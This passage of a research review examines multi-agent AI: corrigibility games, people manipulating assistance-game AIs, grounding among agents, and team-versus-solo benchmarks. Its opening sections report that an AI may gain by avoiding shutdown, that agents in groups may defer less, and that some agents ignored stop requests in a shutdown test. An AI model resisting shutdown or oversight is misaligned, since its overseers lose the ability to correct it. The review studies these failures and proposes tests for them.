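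A more reliable overseer would help in all of these common-payoff games. If the human knows the true payoffs and always picks the best option available, an agent that waits only adds to the human's options, so waiting can't lower the payoff, however many agents there are and however their actions combine. Agrawal and colleagues make this point for two agents that are certain of every payoff, but it also applies to uncertain agents, because what holds for every possible set of payoffs also holds on average. Every failure in their formal model therefore requires a human who sometimes chooses wrongly.

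Real overseers sometimes choose wrongly, and a large group of agents may make this more likely because the human has many more combinations to choose from. The human may also know less than the agents. Garber and colleagues show that an AI with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when its human is perfectly rational.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) suggests that better oversight may also fail to help when agents have conflicting interests. In the paper's model, two agents don't know which of two games they are playing, and each can take one of two actions or ask a human to choose for it. The pair counts as corrigible only if the single equilibrium is for both to ask.

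When two agents share the human's goals and neither's best action depends on what the other does, they ask for advice more as the human becomes more reliable. But if they might be in a game where one agent's gain is the other's loss, in some cases they ask less as the human becomes more reliable. The setting is somewhat artificial because the same human advises both opponents.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also study a defender facing adversaries, as in network security, where only the defender needs to ask a human. If the human is fully rational, on the defender's side and able to see what the adversaries have done, the defender has a reason to ask whenever it is unsure which of its actions is better. This holds for any number of adversaries, so adding parties does not necessarily reduce deference. But if the human is fallible, they expect the defender to ask less as the numbers of adversaries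 and possible actions grow, because the human's answer becomes less informative.

Nobody seems to have solved the non-additive game for more than two agents, and Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether larger groups would fail worse or coordinate more easily. Their model also has a single overseer, so it doesn't cover agents whose different owners give them incompatible instructions, or developers who are racing one another.

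Designers could try to keep the agents' effects roughly additive, for example by giving each agent its own budget and market. They could also stop making deference depend on what an agent expects to learn. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking deference to the human strictly above success at the task and extends its guarantee to agents that create other agents. An agent built this way would have no reason to stop deferring just because its action had become worth 0.55 instead of 0.4.

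### How to test it

This theory concerns idealised agents that calculate expected payoffs, and language models may behave differently. A direct test would give the same model the same tasks alone and in groups, with a simulated overseer who makes mistakes at a known rate. The agents' effects would add up in one condition and interact in another. The theory predicts that agents in a group will ask for approval as often as a lone agent when their effects add up, but may ask less often when their effects interact. Any difference between the group and the lone agent should shrink as the overseer becomes more reliable.

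The additive condition is important because agents in a group might ask humans less often for reasons unrelated to this theory. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams often made less ethical choices than the same model working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of a similar gap in safety to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Neither study measured whether agents wait for human approval. If diffusion of responsibility were the cause, agents would probably ask less often even when their effects added up.

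No experiment appears to have tested whether AIs that accept human correction alone still do so in a group, but two recent tests of single agents could be adapted. One, *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), gave ten models 156 scenarios in which they could act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Most of the scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the user could undo the action. New pairs could differ in whether the agent was alone or in a group. The agents would have to carry out the tasks rather than judge proposed actions, because every model asked less often when it was using tools. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

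In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of agents at work. Across seven models, the agents failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases in three sets of tasks. The agents could check a signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Without that check, the non-compliance rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23% on one set. A group experiment would need signatures too, since a request to stop might come from another agent.

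Failures to stop are so rare that a study would need roughly 3,000 independent runs in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 0.8% to 1.6%. Requests for permission are probably a better place to start, because their frequency varies much more between models.

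## Whether methods for serving one person extend to several

In the off-switch game, a robot learns what its human wants only when the human approves or blocks a plan. In an assistance game, the robot gets more information by watching a person work. It infers what that person values and acts on that. In both games, the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Without the robot, the human would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that saw two staples would infer a strong preference for them and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each,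 worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

The human therefore has a reason to teach the robot, even when doing so has some drawbacks, and misleading it would be self-defeating, because the robot will use whatever it learns for the human's benefit. Later work has extended the one-person method considerably. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10^400 possible goals, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to change over time, but both still assume exactly one human.

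### When people want different things

Fickinger and colleagues extended the game to several people in two papers from 2020. The AI has to weigh people against each other, and in most of their analysis it tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Each person wants to maximise only their own reward, so the person and the AI no longer have the same goal. A person may therefore gain if the AI misunderstands what they want.

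Suppose an AI must choose between two options. Option X is worth 1.0 to Ann and nothing to Ben or Cy. Option Y is worth 0.6 each to Ben and Cy and nothing to Ann. Y is better for the group, with a total value of 1.2 against 1.0 for X. But if Ann reports that X is worth 1.5 to her, an AI that adds up the reports will pick X. Compared with Y, Ann gains 1.0 and Ben and Cy together lose 1.2.

Ben could respond by exaggerating too, and if everybody does so, the AI soon learns very little from the reports. If the AI ignored any report above 1.0, Ann's lie would fail, but Ben could still lie within the limit. If Y were worth only 0.45 each to Ben and Cy, X would be the better option. Ben could still get Y by reporting 0.6.

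A majority vote between X and Y would give nobody a reason to lie, but only because there are two options, and it would choose Y however much Ann cared about X. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that no such fix exists in general. His proof covers any procedure that turns people's choices into a group decision without using chance, can produce at least three outcomes, and lets no single person dictate the result. Under any such procedure, somebody will sometimes have to guess what the others are doing in order to choose well, so honesty can't always be the best policy for everyone.

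The theorem covers much more than elections. Fickinger and colleagues treat each person's demonstration as a ballot and the AI's behaviour as the result. The theorem applies to every possible rule for turning demonstrations into behaviour, so a cleverer AI can't avoid it. Adding chance helps only a little. An AI that picked one person at random and did what that person wanted would give nobody a reason to lie, but it could miss a better compromise. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option is worth 0.8 in total and the random choice only 0.6.

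Gibbard's theorem shows that people must gain by lying in some situations, though these may be rare. In a simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, two people each guided a robot around a small grid. One person cared about two features of the grid almost equally. When the other cared only about one of those features, the first person did best by giving an honest demonstration. When the other cared only about a third feature, the first person did better by giving a misleading one. Working out how to mislead the robot took very little computing time, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect against manipulation.

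Payments can get around the theorem because it assumes that people may have any preferences over the outcomes. If Ann had to pay for the loss she caused whenever her report changed the decision, lying would gain her 1.0 but cost her 1.2. Such payments require everyone to value the options in money or some other shared currency. Fickinger and colleagues look for a solution without this requirement.

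### Making a lie expensive

In their second paper, Fickinger and colleagues start from the fact that people often demonstrate their preferences by doing work that matters to them. A person who works badly in order to mislead the AI then loses some of the benefit of that work. Each person's total reward is

β × (value of their own work) + (value of what the AI does)

where β measures how much the person's own work matters compared with the AI's action. Let γ be the smallest amount that anyone loses by doing something other than their best work, and let M be the most that the AI's action can be worth to anyone. A lie costs at least βγ and gains at most M. Honest work is therefore everyone's best choice, whatever the others do, if

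β > M/γ

If all rewards are whole numbers, γ is at least 1, so it is enough for β to exceed M. (Fickinger and colleagues define M as the most a single step can be worth. If the AI takes many steps, M has to cover all of them.)

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy each work for some days before the AI takes over, and pretending to like X more than she does would make Ann worse off by at least 0.1 a day. The lie can gain her at most 1.0, so if she has to keep it up for more than ten days, it leaves her worse off overall. This works without a dictator and with any number of options. It is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, which concerns people who care only about the group's decision, because Ann, Ben and Cy also care about what they do before it.

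A smaller β can still help. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and one of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two vote for the second and third options, voting honestly for the first produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average. Voting for the second option instead makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so the voter switches. Now suppose that each voter must first do what they vote for, with β equal to 1. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 and switching is worth 0.4 + 0.4, so the voter stays honest. Across all sets of values that add up to 1, the share that can give a voter a reason to switch falls from a third to a ninth.

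The full condition is hard to meet, though. In the grid simulation, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100. People have to get most of their reward from their own work, which is least likely when the AI is very productive. In the office-supplies example, the robot makes up to 50 times as many items as the human.

The condition doesn't fit people who only send instructions. They do none of the work, so β is close to zero, and they lose nothing by calling a request urgent. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than a day. The researchers suggest that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. A company could apply the same idea by letting everyone see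 who marked each request as urgent, or by limiting how many urgent requests each person can make. Either would discourage exaggeration, though probably not enough to guarantee honesty.

Another approach is to limit what a lie can achieve. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a training method based on the median person's reward, which one person can't shift much by exaggerating. The median value of X is 0 and that of Y is 0.6, so Ann couldn't get X chosen by claiming it was worth 1.5 to her, even if that were true. The paper finds a general trade-off of this kind between encouraging honesty and serving people's actual preferences.

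Even honest choices can also leave out information the AI needs. If the two people in the earlier example each choose their favourite option, worth 0.6, an AI watching them will never learn about the compromise. Fickinger and colleagues prove that an AI that watches first and then commits to an action loses nothing when it serves one person who always chooses well. With several such people, its losses can keep growing for as long as it acts. The researchers suggest having the AI carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't made it before, so that people also reveal their second and third choices.

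### Whose wishes count

Even an AI that knew everyone's preferences perfectly would need a rule for combining them. Suppose two people rate one restaurant 10 and 3, and another 6 and 6. Maximising the total rating favours the first restaurant, 13 to 12, but maximising the lowest rating favours the second, 6 to 3. Neither rule is a mistake, and a more capable model would still have to choose between them.

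Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave 1,200 conflicts of this kind to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. When the request didn't mention who should settle the trade-off, the models picked an option 93% to 98% of the time. When the users said they wanted to decide how to balance their preferences and asked to be consulted first, the models picked an option only once in 3,600 responses. When the users left the decision to them, the models always picked one.

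All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use. Without that instruction, they differed in how often their choices matched each rule. So a group that asks for a recommendation will usually get one, but how it balances the members will depend partly on which model the group uses. This is easy to fix, since adding a sentence or two to the request was enough to make the models ask.

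### Keeping track of everyone

An assistant can also fail people by forgetting what they said or confusing one person with another. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tests for these failures separately by fixing in advance whose instructions take priority and who may see what. The study covers 26 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-5.3, and uses other language models to play the users in its longer conversations.

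Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. GLM-5.3 found a valid time in 80% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so in just under 70%. The researchers reran the task on four older models with one organiser who knew everyone's calendar and spoke for them all. Under the same constraints, success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2's rate, for example, rose from 63% to 94% when people gave their availability at the start.

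The researchers conclude that tracking each person separately is the main difficulty. That is probably right, but the organiser also spares the model from negotiating with several people who each push for the time they prefer. The results also depend heavily on how the simulated users behave, as success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them.

The results for conflicting instructions are less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 94% of the requirements when users' requests were compatible and 87% when they conflicted. For stronger models, a drop like this may be due to harder requests in the conflicting cases rather than to the extra users. When the researchers presented each highest-authority user's request alone, GPT-5.2 did no better and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse. Only the two weaker models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B, improved.

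Extra users can even make an assistant safer. GPT-5.2 leaked confidential information in 32% of conversations when it was alone with someone trying to extract it, but in none when other users were present. However, it also became so cautious that it gave authorised users what they asked for only 60% of the time, compared with more than 99% when they were alone with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, leaked more when others were present.

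### How much each additional user costs

*ORG-AGENT* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores on the same tests change with the number of users. It compared GPT-4o-mini alone with GPT-4o-mini inside Org-Agent, a system that splits a job into steps, works out which steps depend on others and records what it has learned.

| Task | Number of users | Points lost per added user, plain model | Points lost per added user, Org-Agent |
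|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which instructions to accept | 2–20 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Carrying out instructions | 2–10 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 2–10 | 4.58 | 1.67 |

At 4.58 points per person, going from two users to ten would lower the plain model's score by about 37 points. These estimates come from straight lines fitted to scattered results, and the line for meetings is based on only 108 scenarios. A meeting of ten is also harder to schedule than a meeting of two, even for a human secretary, so some of the drop does not come from mixing people up.

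GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, is weak by current standards. Zhuang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scheduled 76% of meetings successfully without Org-Agent, compared with 37% for GPT-4o-mini. But they report the effect of group size only for GPT-4o-mini. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* also finds that scheduling meetings succeeds less often for larger groups, of up to 20 people. The best models in that study are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, though they are no longer the best available.

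Leading models also struggle to plan for a group. In *GroupTravelBench*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one agent plan trips for groups of two to six simulated travellers. Every model they tested produced a feasible itinerary less than 12% of the time. On a recent benchmark with a single traveller, the best models score close to 80%. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the number of travellers may explain only part of the gap.

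The group benchmark also scores fairness, by dividing the least satisfied traveller's result by the most satisfied traveller's. This score would be a poor way to compare groups of different sizes, because those two results tend to be further apart in a larger group. If each person's satisfaction were a random number between zero and some maximum, the score would average 50% for two people and 17% for six, even though the agent favoured nobody.

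Better record-keeping should help with tracking, but general-purpose memory software may not provide it. *GroupMemBench* (2026) tests memory of group conversations and finds that a simple keyword search matches or beats most leading memory systems. Zhuang and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked which decision they themselves had been trying to finalise. The keyword search found a colleague's decision, which shared more words with the question. Org-Agent searched only the user's own messages and found the right decision.

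Org-Agent's improvements were uneven. With Qwen3-32B, it raised the success rate for meetings from 36% to 52%, but the share of unauthorised users whom the assistant correctly refused fell from 64% to 47%. An organisation that shares one assistant among its staff would be wise to enforce access rules outside the model, even if the model is good at remembering who is who.

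## Whether shared understanding between two extends to a group

An assistant that remembers exactly who said what may still not know whether anyone understood what was said. People find out whether they have been understood during the conversation itself. Clark and Brennan quote an exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Alan can't be sure that she has understood his question until she says "no".

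Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod, steady attention or a reply that makes sense, rather than assuming it until somebody complains. They want stronger evidence when details matter. When British telephone operators read out a number, callers repeated it back more than 70% of the time.

Some parts of reaching a shared understanding are harder in writing. The recipient of an e-mail can reread it, but the sender can't see whether the recipient is paying attention, and even a brief acknowledgement like "uh huh" takes a separate message. Agents that communicate in writing have the same difficulty, even when there are only two.

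### More than one listener

Suppose an agent tells fifteen others that a database will be closed to changes from noon, and one replies "understood". That reply is evidence that one agent understood, but it is almost no evidence that the other fourteen did.

Now one listener asks privately which time zone the sender means. The sender answers, and the two of them understand each other. The other fourteen may still be working to noon in the wrong time zone, and they don't know that anyone asked. This can't happen in a pair, because every correction reaches both members.

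Some listeners also can't easily ask for clarification. Linguists distinguish side participants, who are part of a conversation but aren't being addressed, from overhearers, who have no right to interrupt. Side participants generally work more efficiently with the speaker afterwards than overhearers who heard the same words. An agent that reads the log of a finished discussion is in the same position as an overhearer.

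People can still reach a shared understanding in groups. Frank and colleagues at Stanford University recorded 98 games in which a speaker repeatedly described objects to between one and five listeners. Larger groups tended to use more words, but most groups of every size settled on shorter descriptions as the game went on.

Using more words with a group makes sense if, as Clark and Brennan argue, people try to minimise the total work that speaker and listener do between them. In a pair, a rough description followed by a question may take less work than a perfect description. With fifteen listeners, a rough description could prompt fifteen questions, so being clearer at the start saves work.

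People also respond on each other's behalf. Eshghi and Healey call this grounding by proxy in *Collective Contexts in Conversation*. They found that when several people act as a unit, one who stays silent can share the same understanding as one who responds. An agent could likewise acknowledge a message for its whole team, but the sender would learn little from this unless the other members had the same information and were likely to interpret the message the same way.

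### Knowing that the others know

Geurts (2024) compares two ways for Betty to tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town. If she e-mails them separately, both know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she sends one message to both, each can also see that she has told the other. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

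Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed how much this difference can matter. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner at whichever restaurant, A or B, their favourite chef is working in. Anyone who goes to B alone must pay a very high parking fee.

| | Chef is at A | Chef is at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Both go to A** | 2 each | 0 each |
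| **Both go to B** | 0 each | 2 each |
| **They go to different restaurants** | 0 for the one at A, −4 for the one at B | 0 for the one at A, −4 for the one at B |

The chef is at A 51% of the time, and only Lizzi learns where he is. If both always went to A, each would get 1.02 on average. To do better, they arrange for Lizzi's computer to e-mail Joanna's whenever the chef is at B. Joanna's computer automatically confirms receipt, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

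Going to B is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to go there too. Assume that Lizzi goes to A when the chef is there. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is probably at A, so she goes to A.
2. If Lizzi sends a message and gets no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation got lost. The message is slightly more likely to be the one, because a confirmation can go missing only if the message arrived. Joanna has therefore probably heard nothing and is going to A. So Lizzi goes to A, although she knows the chef is at B.
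3. If Joanna gets the first message but no further one, Lizzi has probably received no confirmation and is going to A. So Joanna goes to A as well.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so both go to A even after a thousand confirmations. Rubinstein recognised that nobody would expect people to act this way. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Harvey Lederman blames the assumption that the players' perfect rationality is itself common knowledge. If one player thinks the other is sufficiently likely to go to B regardless, a few messages are enough for both to go there.

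The result also depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for going to B alone were 1 instead of 4, a one-third chance that the other would go too would be enough to justify going, and both could go to B as soon as the first message arrived.

Switching off the confirmations can also help, as the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed. If there are no replies and 1% of messages get lost, Lizzi is 99% sure that Joanna has her message, and both can go to B. A single confirmation does little harm if both know that no more will follow, since they can still meet at B on 98% of the evenings when the chef is there. The problem arises when an exchange has no agreed end and somebody is always waiting for another reply. Designers of agents can avoid this by fixing in advance which message is the last.

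### What a public channel fixes

In a group of sixteen, each agent may need a belief about what each of the other fifteen knows, which makes 240 beliefs, compared with two in a pair. Each of those fifteen also has beliefs about fifteen agents, so the group has 3,600 beliefs about one another's beliefs. A pair still has only two. The next level has 54,000 beliefs for the group. In general, n agents have n(n − 1)^k beliefs at level k.

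No group needs to track all these beliefs separately. If every agent is sure to read a shared channel, each can rely on the single belief that everyone has seen the latest post.

How the channels connect the agents matters too. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a model by Michael Chwe, which also fits a change of file format. Four agents will each switch to a new format only if at least three of the four switch. Two linked agents know each other's requirements, and everyone knows who is linked to whom.

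Suppose the four links form a square. Agent 1 knows that its neighbours, 2 and 4, would join a group of three, so it knows that three agents, including itself, are willing. But agent 2 has no link to agent 4, and as far as agent 1 knows, agent 3 might refuse to switch at all. In that case, agent 2 would know of only one willing partner, agent 1, and would not switch. Agent 1 can't take that risk, and neither can the others, so nobody switches.

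If the same number of links instead joins agents 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle and attaches agent 4 to agent 3, the three in the triangle can switch, because their willingness is common knowledge among them. The number of links alone therefore doesn't determine whether agents can switch.

Public meetings may not be enough for a group to coordinate if its members never all meet at once. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two players that meet this way. A common source of information is more promising, as *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* finds that two players can coordinate if a mediator informs both in the same way and few enough messages get lost.

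The share of messages that can be lost depends on the size of the group, as in the minimum-effort game. With the restaurant payoffs, a mediator's messages to a pair would need to arrive more than two-thirds of the time. If sixteen people all had to turn up and messages got lost independently, each message would need to arrive more than 97.3% of the time.

Even a channel open to everyone can't guarantee common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an announcement can fail to create it if somebody misses the announcement, or suspects that somebody else missed or misunderstood it. Agents also read messages at different times, and some may commit themselves before reading the latest one, which makes strict common knowledge of a message impossible.

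Common p-belief, a weaker condition than common knowledge, is often enough for coordination. With p at 95%, everyone is at least 95% sure of the fact, at least 95% sure that everyone else is that sure, and so on. A reliable channel can produce common p-belief, but only about facts that somebody posts to it.

### What language models lose in pairs

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, tested grounding directly by giving two copies of a model different parts of a puzzle and letting them talk until one declared the job finished. Neither copy had enough information to solve the puzzle alone. The researchers ran 32 tasks 50 times on each of 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, pairs scored 28% lower than a single copy with the whole puzzle.

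| Type of task | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding routes and other spatial tasks | 75% | 70% | 43% |
| Working out relationships | 90% | 87% | 70% |
| Satisfying constraints, as in scheduling | 87% | 84% | 74% |

The middle column shows that a single agent lost only a few points when it had to merge the two partial views, so merging them was not the main problem. Sun and colleagues attribute 80% to 86% of the loss to working with a partner.

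Four faults were common: agents stated things that neither had seen, failed to ask their partner for missing facts, never combined their two views, and accepted answers without checking them. In one maze, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first move and then declared the job finished. In another, one copy drew a combined map with a wall on it, planned a route through the wall and stopped before its partner could object.

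Adding four instructions, one for each fault, recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). Conversations fell from 18 turns to 16 on average, although individual messages grew longer. This is good evidence that explicit grounding helps, at least for pairs. More capable models lost less, and on the constraint tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone. Sun and colleagues did not test groups of three or more agents.

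### Facts that only one member has

Psychologists use a standard test, called a hidden profile, to see whether a group pools what its members know. The facts given to everyone favour a wrong answer. Other facts, each given to only one member, together point to the right answer, and nobody knows which facts the others lack. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of such studies with people, which found that groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones and reached the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

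Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose where to send evacuees. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out West City, and the other two agents' facts rule out East Town, so North Hill is the right answer.

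On three such tasks, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 1%, 23% and 73%. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's groups did best, at 67%, while GPT-5 Nano's were no more accurate after discussion.

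Li and colleagues tested why groups failed by making every agent state all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 93% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 98%. The models could use the facts well once an agent had stated them.

Full disclosure would be impractical for agents with thousands of facts each, but a lighter procedure also worked. In two rounds, each agent offered one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%.

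These numbers don't show how often ordinary teams fail. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents working alone usually got right when they had all the facts and wrong when they didn't.

The effect of group size is also uncertain. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, 6 in groups of five, 20 in groups of six and 1 in groups of seven. Each size had different tasks, and sizes above four had only five tasks each, so harder tasks may explain much of the decline.

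Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models, with 400 episodes for each. Groups of four chose between two options in decisions such as whom to hire. Mythos 5's groups were right about 85% of the time, and the other models' groups between 17% and 36%. A single agent with every fact was right nearly 100% of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so for most models the shared facts were worse than no information. Mythos 5's results show that a better model can close most, but not all, of the gap between a group and a fully informed agent.

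### When to believe a lone voice

Sharing a private fact achieves nothing if the others don't believe it, but an agent that believes everything is easy to deceive. Anthropic tested this risk too. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. The scouts' information partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. The researchers did not warn the agent, which could detect the liar only by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

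If a designer made agents more willing to trust a claim from only one member, they would listen to the member with the decisive fact, but also to the lying scout. Making agents more sceptical would protect them from the scout but leave the decisive fact unused. Anthropic concludes that no general level of trust can solve both problems.

HiddenBench supports the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to argue against the rest, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%.

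However, the lying scout contradicts what other scouts have seen, while the member with a private fact contradicts only the conclusion of others who have no information on that point. An agent that considered who was in a position to know would therefore have reason to doubt the scout and listen to the member.

This would not catch a liar who invented a fact nobody else could check. To catch such a liar, a group needs a record of who has been reliable, and Anthropic points out that agents currently have no reputation to lose.

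### How much of grounding theory carries over

Clark and Brennan's standard, understanding that is good enough for the purpose, makes sense for any number of parties. In a group, though, somebody has to decide who must understand and who needs to know that they do. It may be enough for most agents to read a routine notice. But if a change fails unless all sixteen agents join in, each should repeat back the essential details where the others can see them. A question and its answer can settle a misunderstanding between two parties, but in a group they do so only if everyone affected sees both.

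Hidden profiles expose a larger gap. Grounding concerns whether people have understood what was said, but these groups mostly fail because nobody mentions the decisive fact. Even perfect acknowledgements would not reveal it. Groups therefore also need a procedure for drawing out what each member knows, like the one that Li and colleagues tested.

How fast the losses grow with each new member remains unknown. Sun and colleagues studied only pairs, Anthropic's groups all had four members, and HiddenBench changed the tasks along with the group size. A better test would divide the same facts among two, four and eight agents, and would send corrections privately in some runs and publicly in others. If the argument about private corrections is right, the choice of channel should make no difference in pairs but matter more as the group grows.

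## Comparing a team of agents with a single agent

In HiddenBench, groups of agents scored much lower than single agents with all the same facts. Without that comparison, the groups' low scores could mean either that the agents worked badly together or just that the questions were hard.

A comparison is even more necessary when agents share a scarce resource, because someone will get less than they wanted however well the agents cooperate. To judge the group, an experimenter needs to know the best possible result and what a single agent would have achieved in the same situation.

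### What each control rules out

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared several ways of serving people whose requests compete for one resource. The study ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models in each, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Solo agent | One agent works for one user, who owns all the tasks | Whether the tasks are too hard for the model |
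| Coordinator | One agent receives every user's request and acts for everyone | Whether serving several people is hard even for one agent |
| Silent team | Each user has a separate agent, and the agents cannot message one another | Whether messages help or harm |
| Peer-to-peer team | Each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another | How well separate agents do when they can talk |

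A solo agent's success shows that the tasks are within the model's ability. If a coordinator also does well, the number of users can't fully explain a team's failures. Paliskara and colleagues ran the solo agent in only two of their four settings, because in the other two it would have duplicated the coordinator.

Another control is to give the team and the single agent the same number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Five agents usually do more thinking than one, so a team may win simply because it uses more tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same total number of reasoning tokens and asked them questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% and the teams between 31% and 38%. No team was significantly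 better than the single agent at larger budgets either. With only 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, four of the five teams had a higher average than the single agent.

A mathematical proof shows that the best possible single agent can't do worse than a team if it sees everything the team's agents see, because it could write their messages to itself and then make the same decision. But the proof assumes that this agent makes perfect use of everything it reads and can think for as long as it needs. Real models overlook facts in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela argue that teams can catch up when this happens.

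A team can use the same number of tokens as a single agent and still get more information, because it may run more searches or open more files. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) tried to remove this difference by using one model, giving every design the same tools and prompt template, and switching off web search. The total amount of computing still varied. Agents organised in five different ways forecast 100 prediction-market questions, and no two designs differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. A fair comparison may therefore need many more than 100 questions.

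### A shared computing budget

In 25 of the *Worse Together* scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight on a token budget that cannot cover them all. In one, four researchers' 92 jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's jobs supply evidence for a launch decision on Monday, Viktor's are for a paper, Omar's are routine checks, and Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. One sensible plan would be to run all 40 of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's ten, using 99 million tokens, and stop the rest.

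The jobs start automatically, so somebody has to stop some of them. If nobody does, together they use 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in just over five hours. Each researcher's work takes about fifteen hours, so little or nothing gets finished.

Silent teams did not do much better than that. Across the scenarios, they achieved 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Teams whose agents could message each other reached 30% and 12%, and a coordinator, a single agent acting for everyone, reached 64% and 32%. Messages helped, but the teams that used them still achieved less than half as much as the coordinator.

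Sonnet 5's results also show why the single-agent control matters. Its peer-to-peer teams missed 88% of the possible value, but its coordinator missed 68% with no other agent to coordinate with, so poor coordination probably explains only part of the teams' shortfall.

In larger teams, a smaller share of agents ever tried to act. With Sonnet 5, the share fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16, or from about 2.6 agents to 1.6. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, though the study did not test that explanation. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the number of agents that tried to act rose from about three to four. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so team size may not be the only cause.

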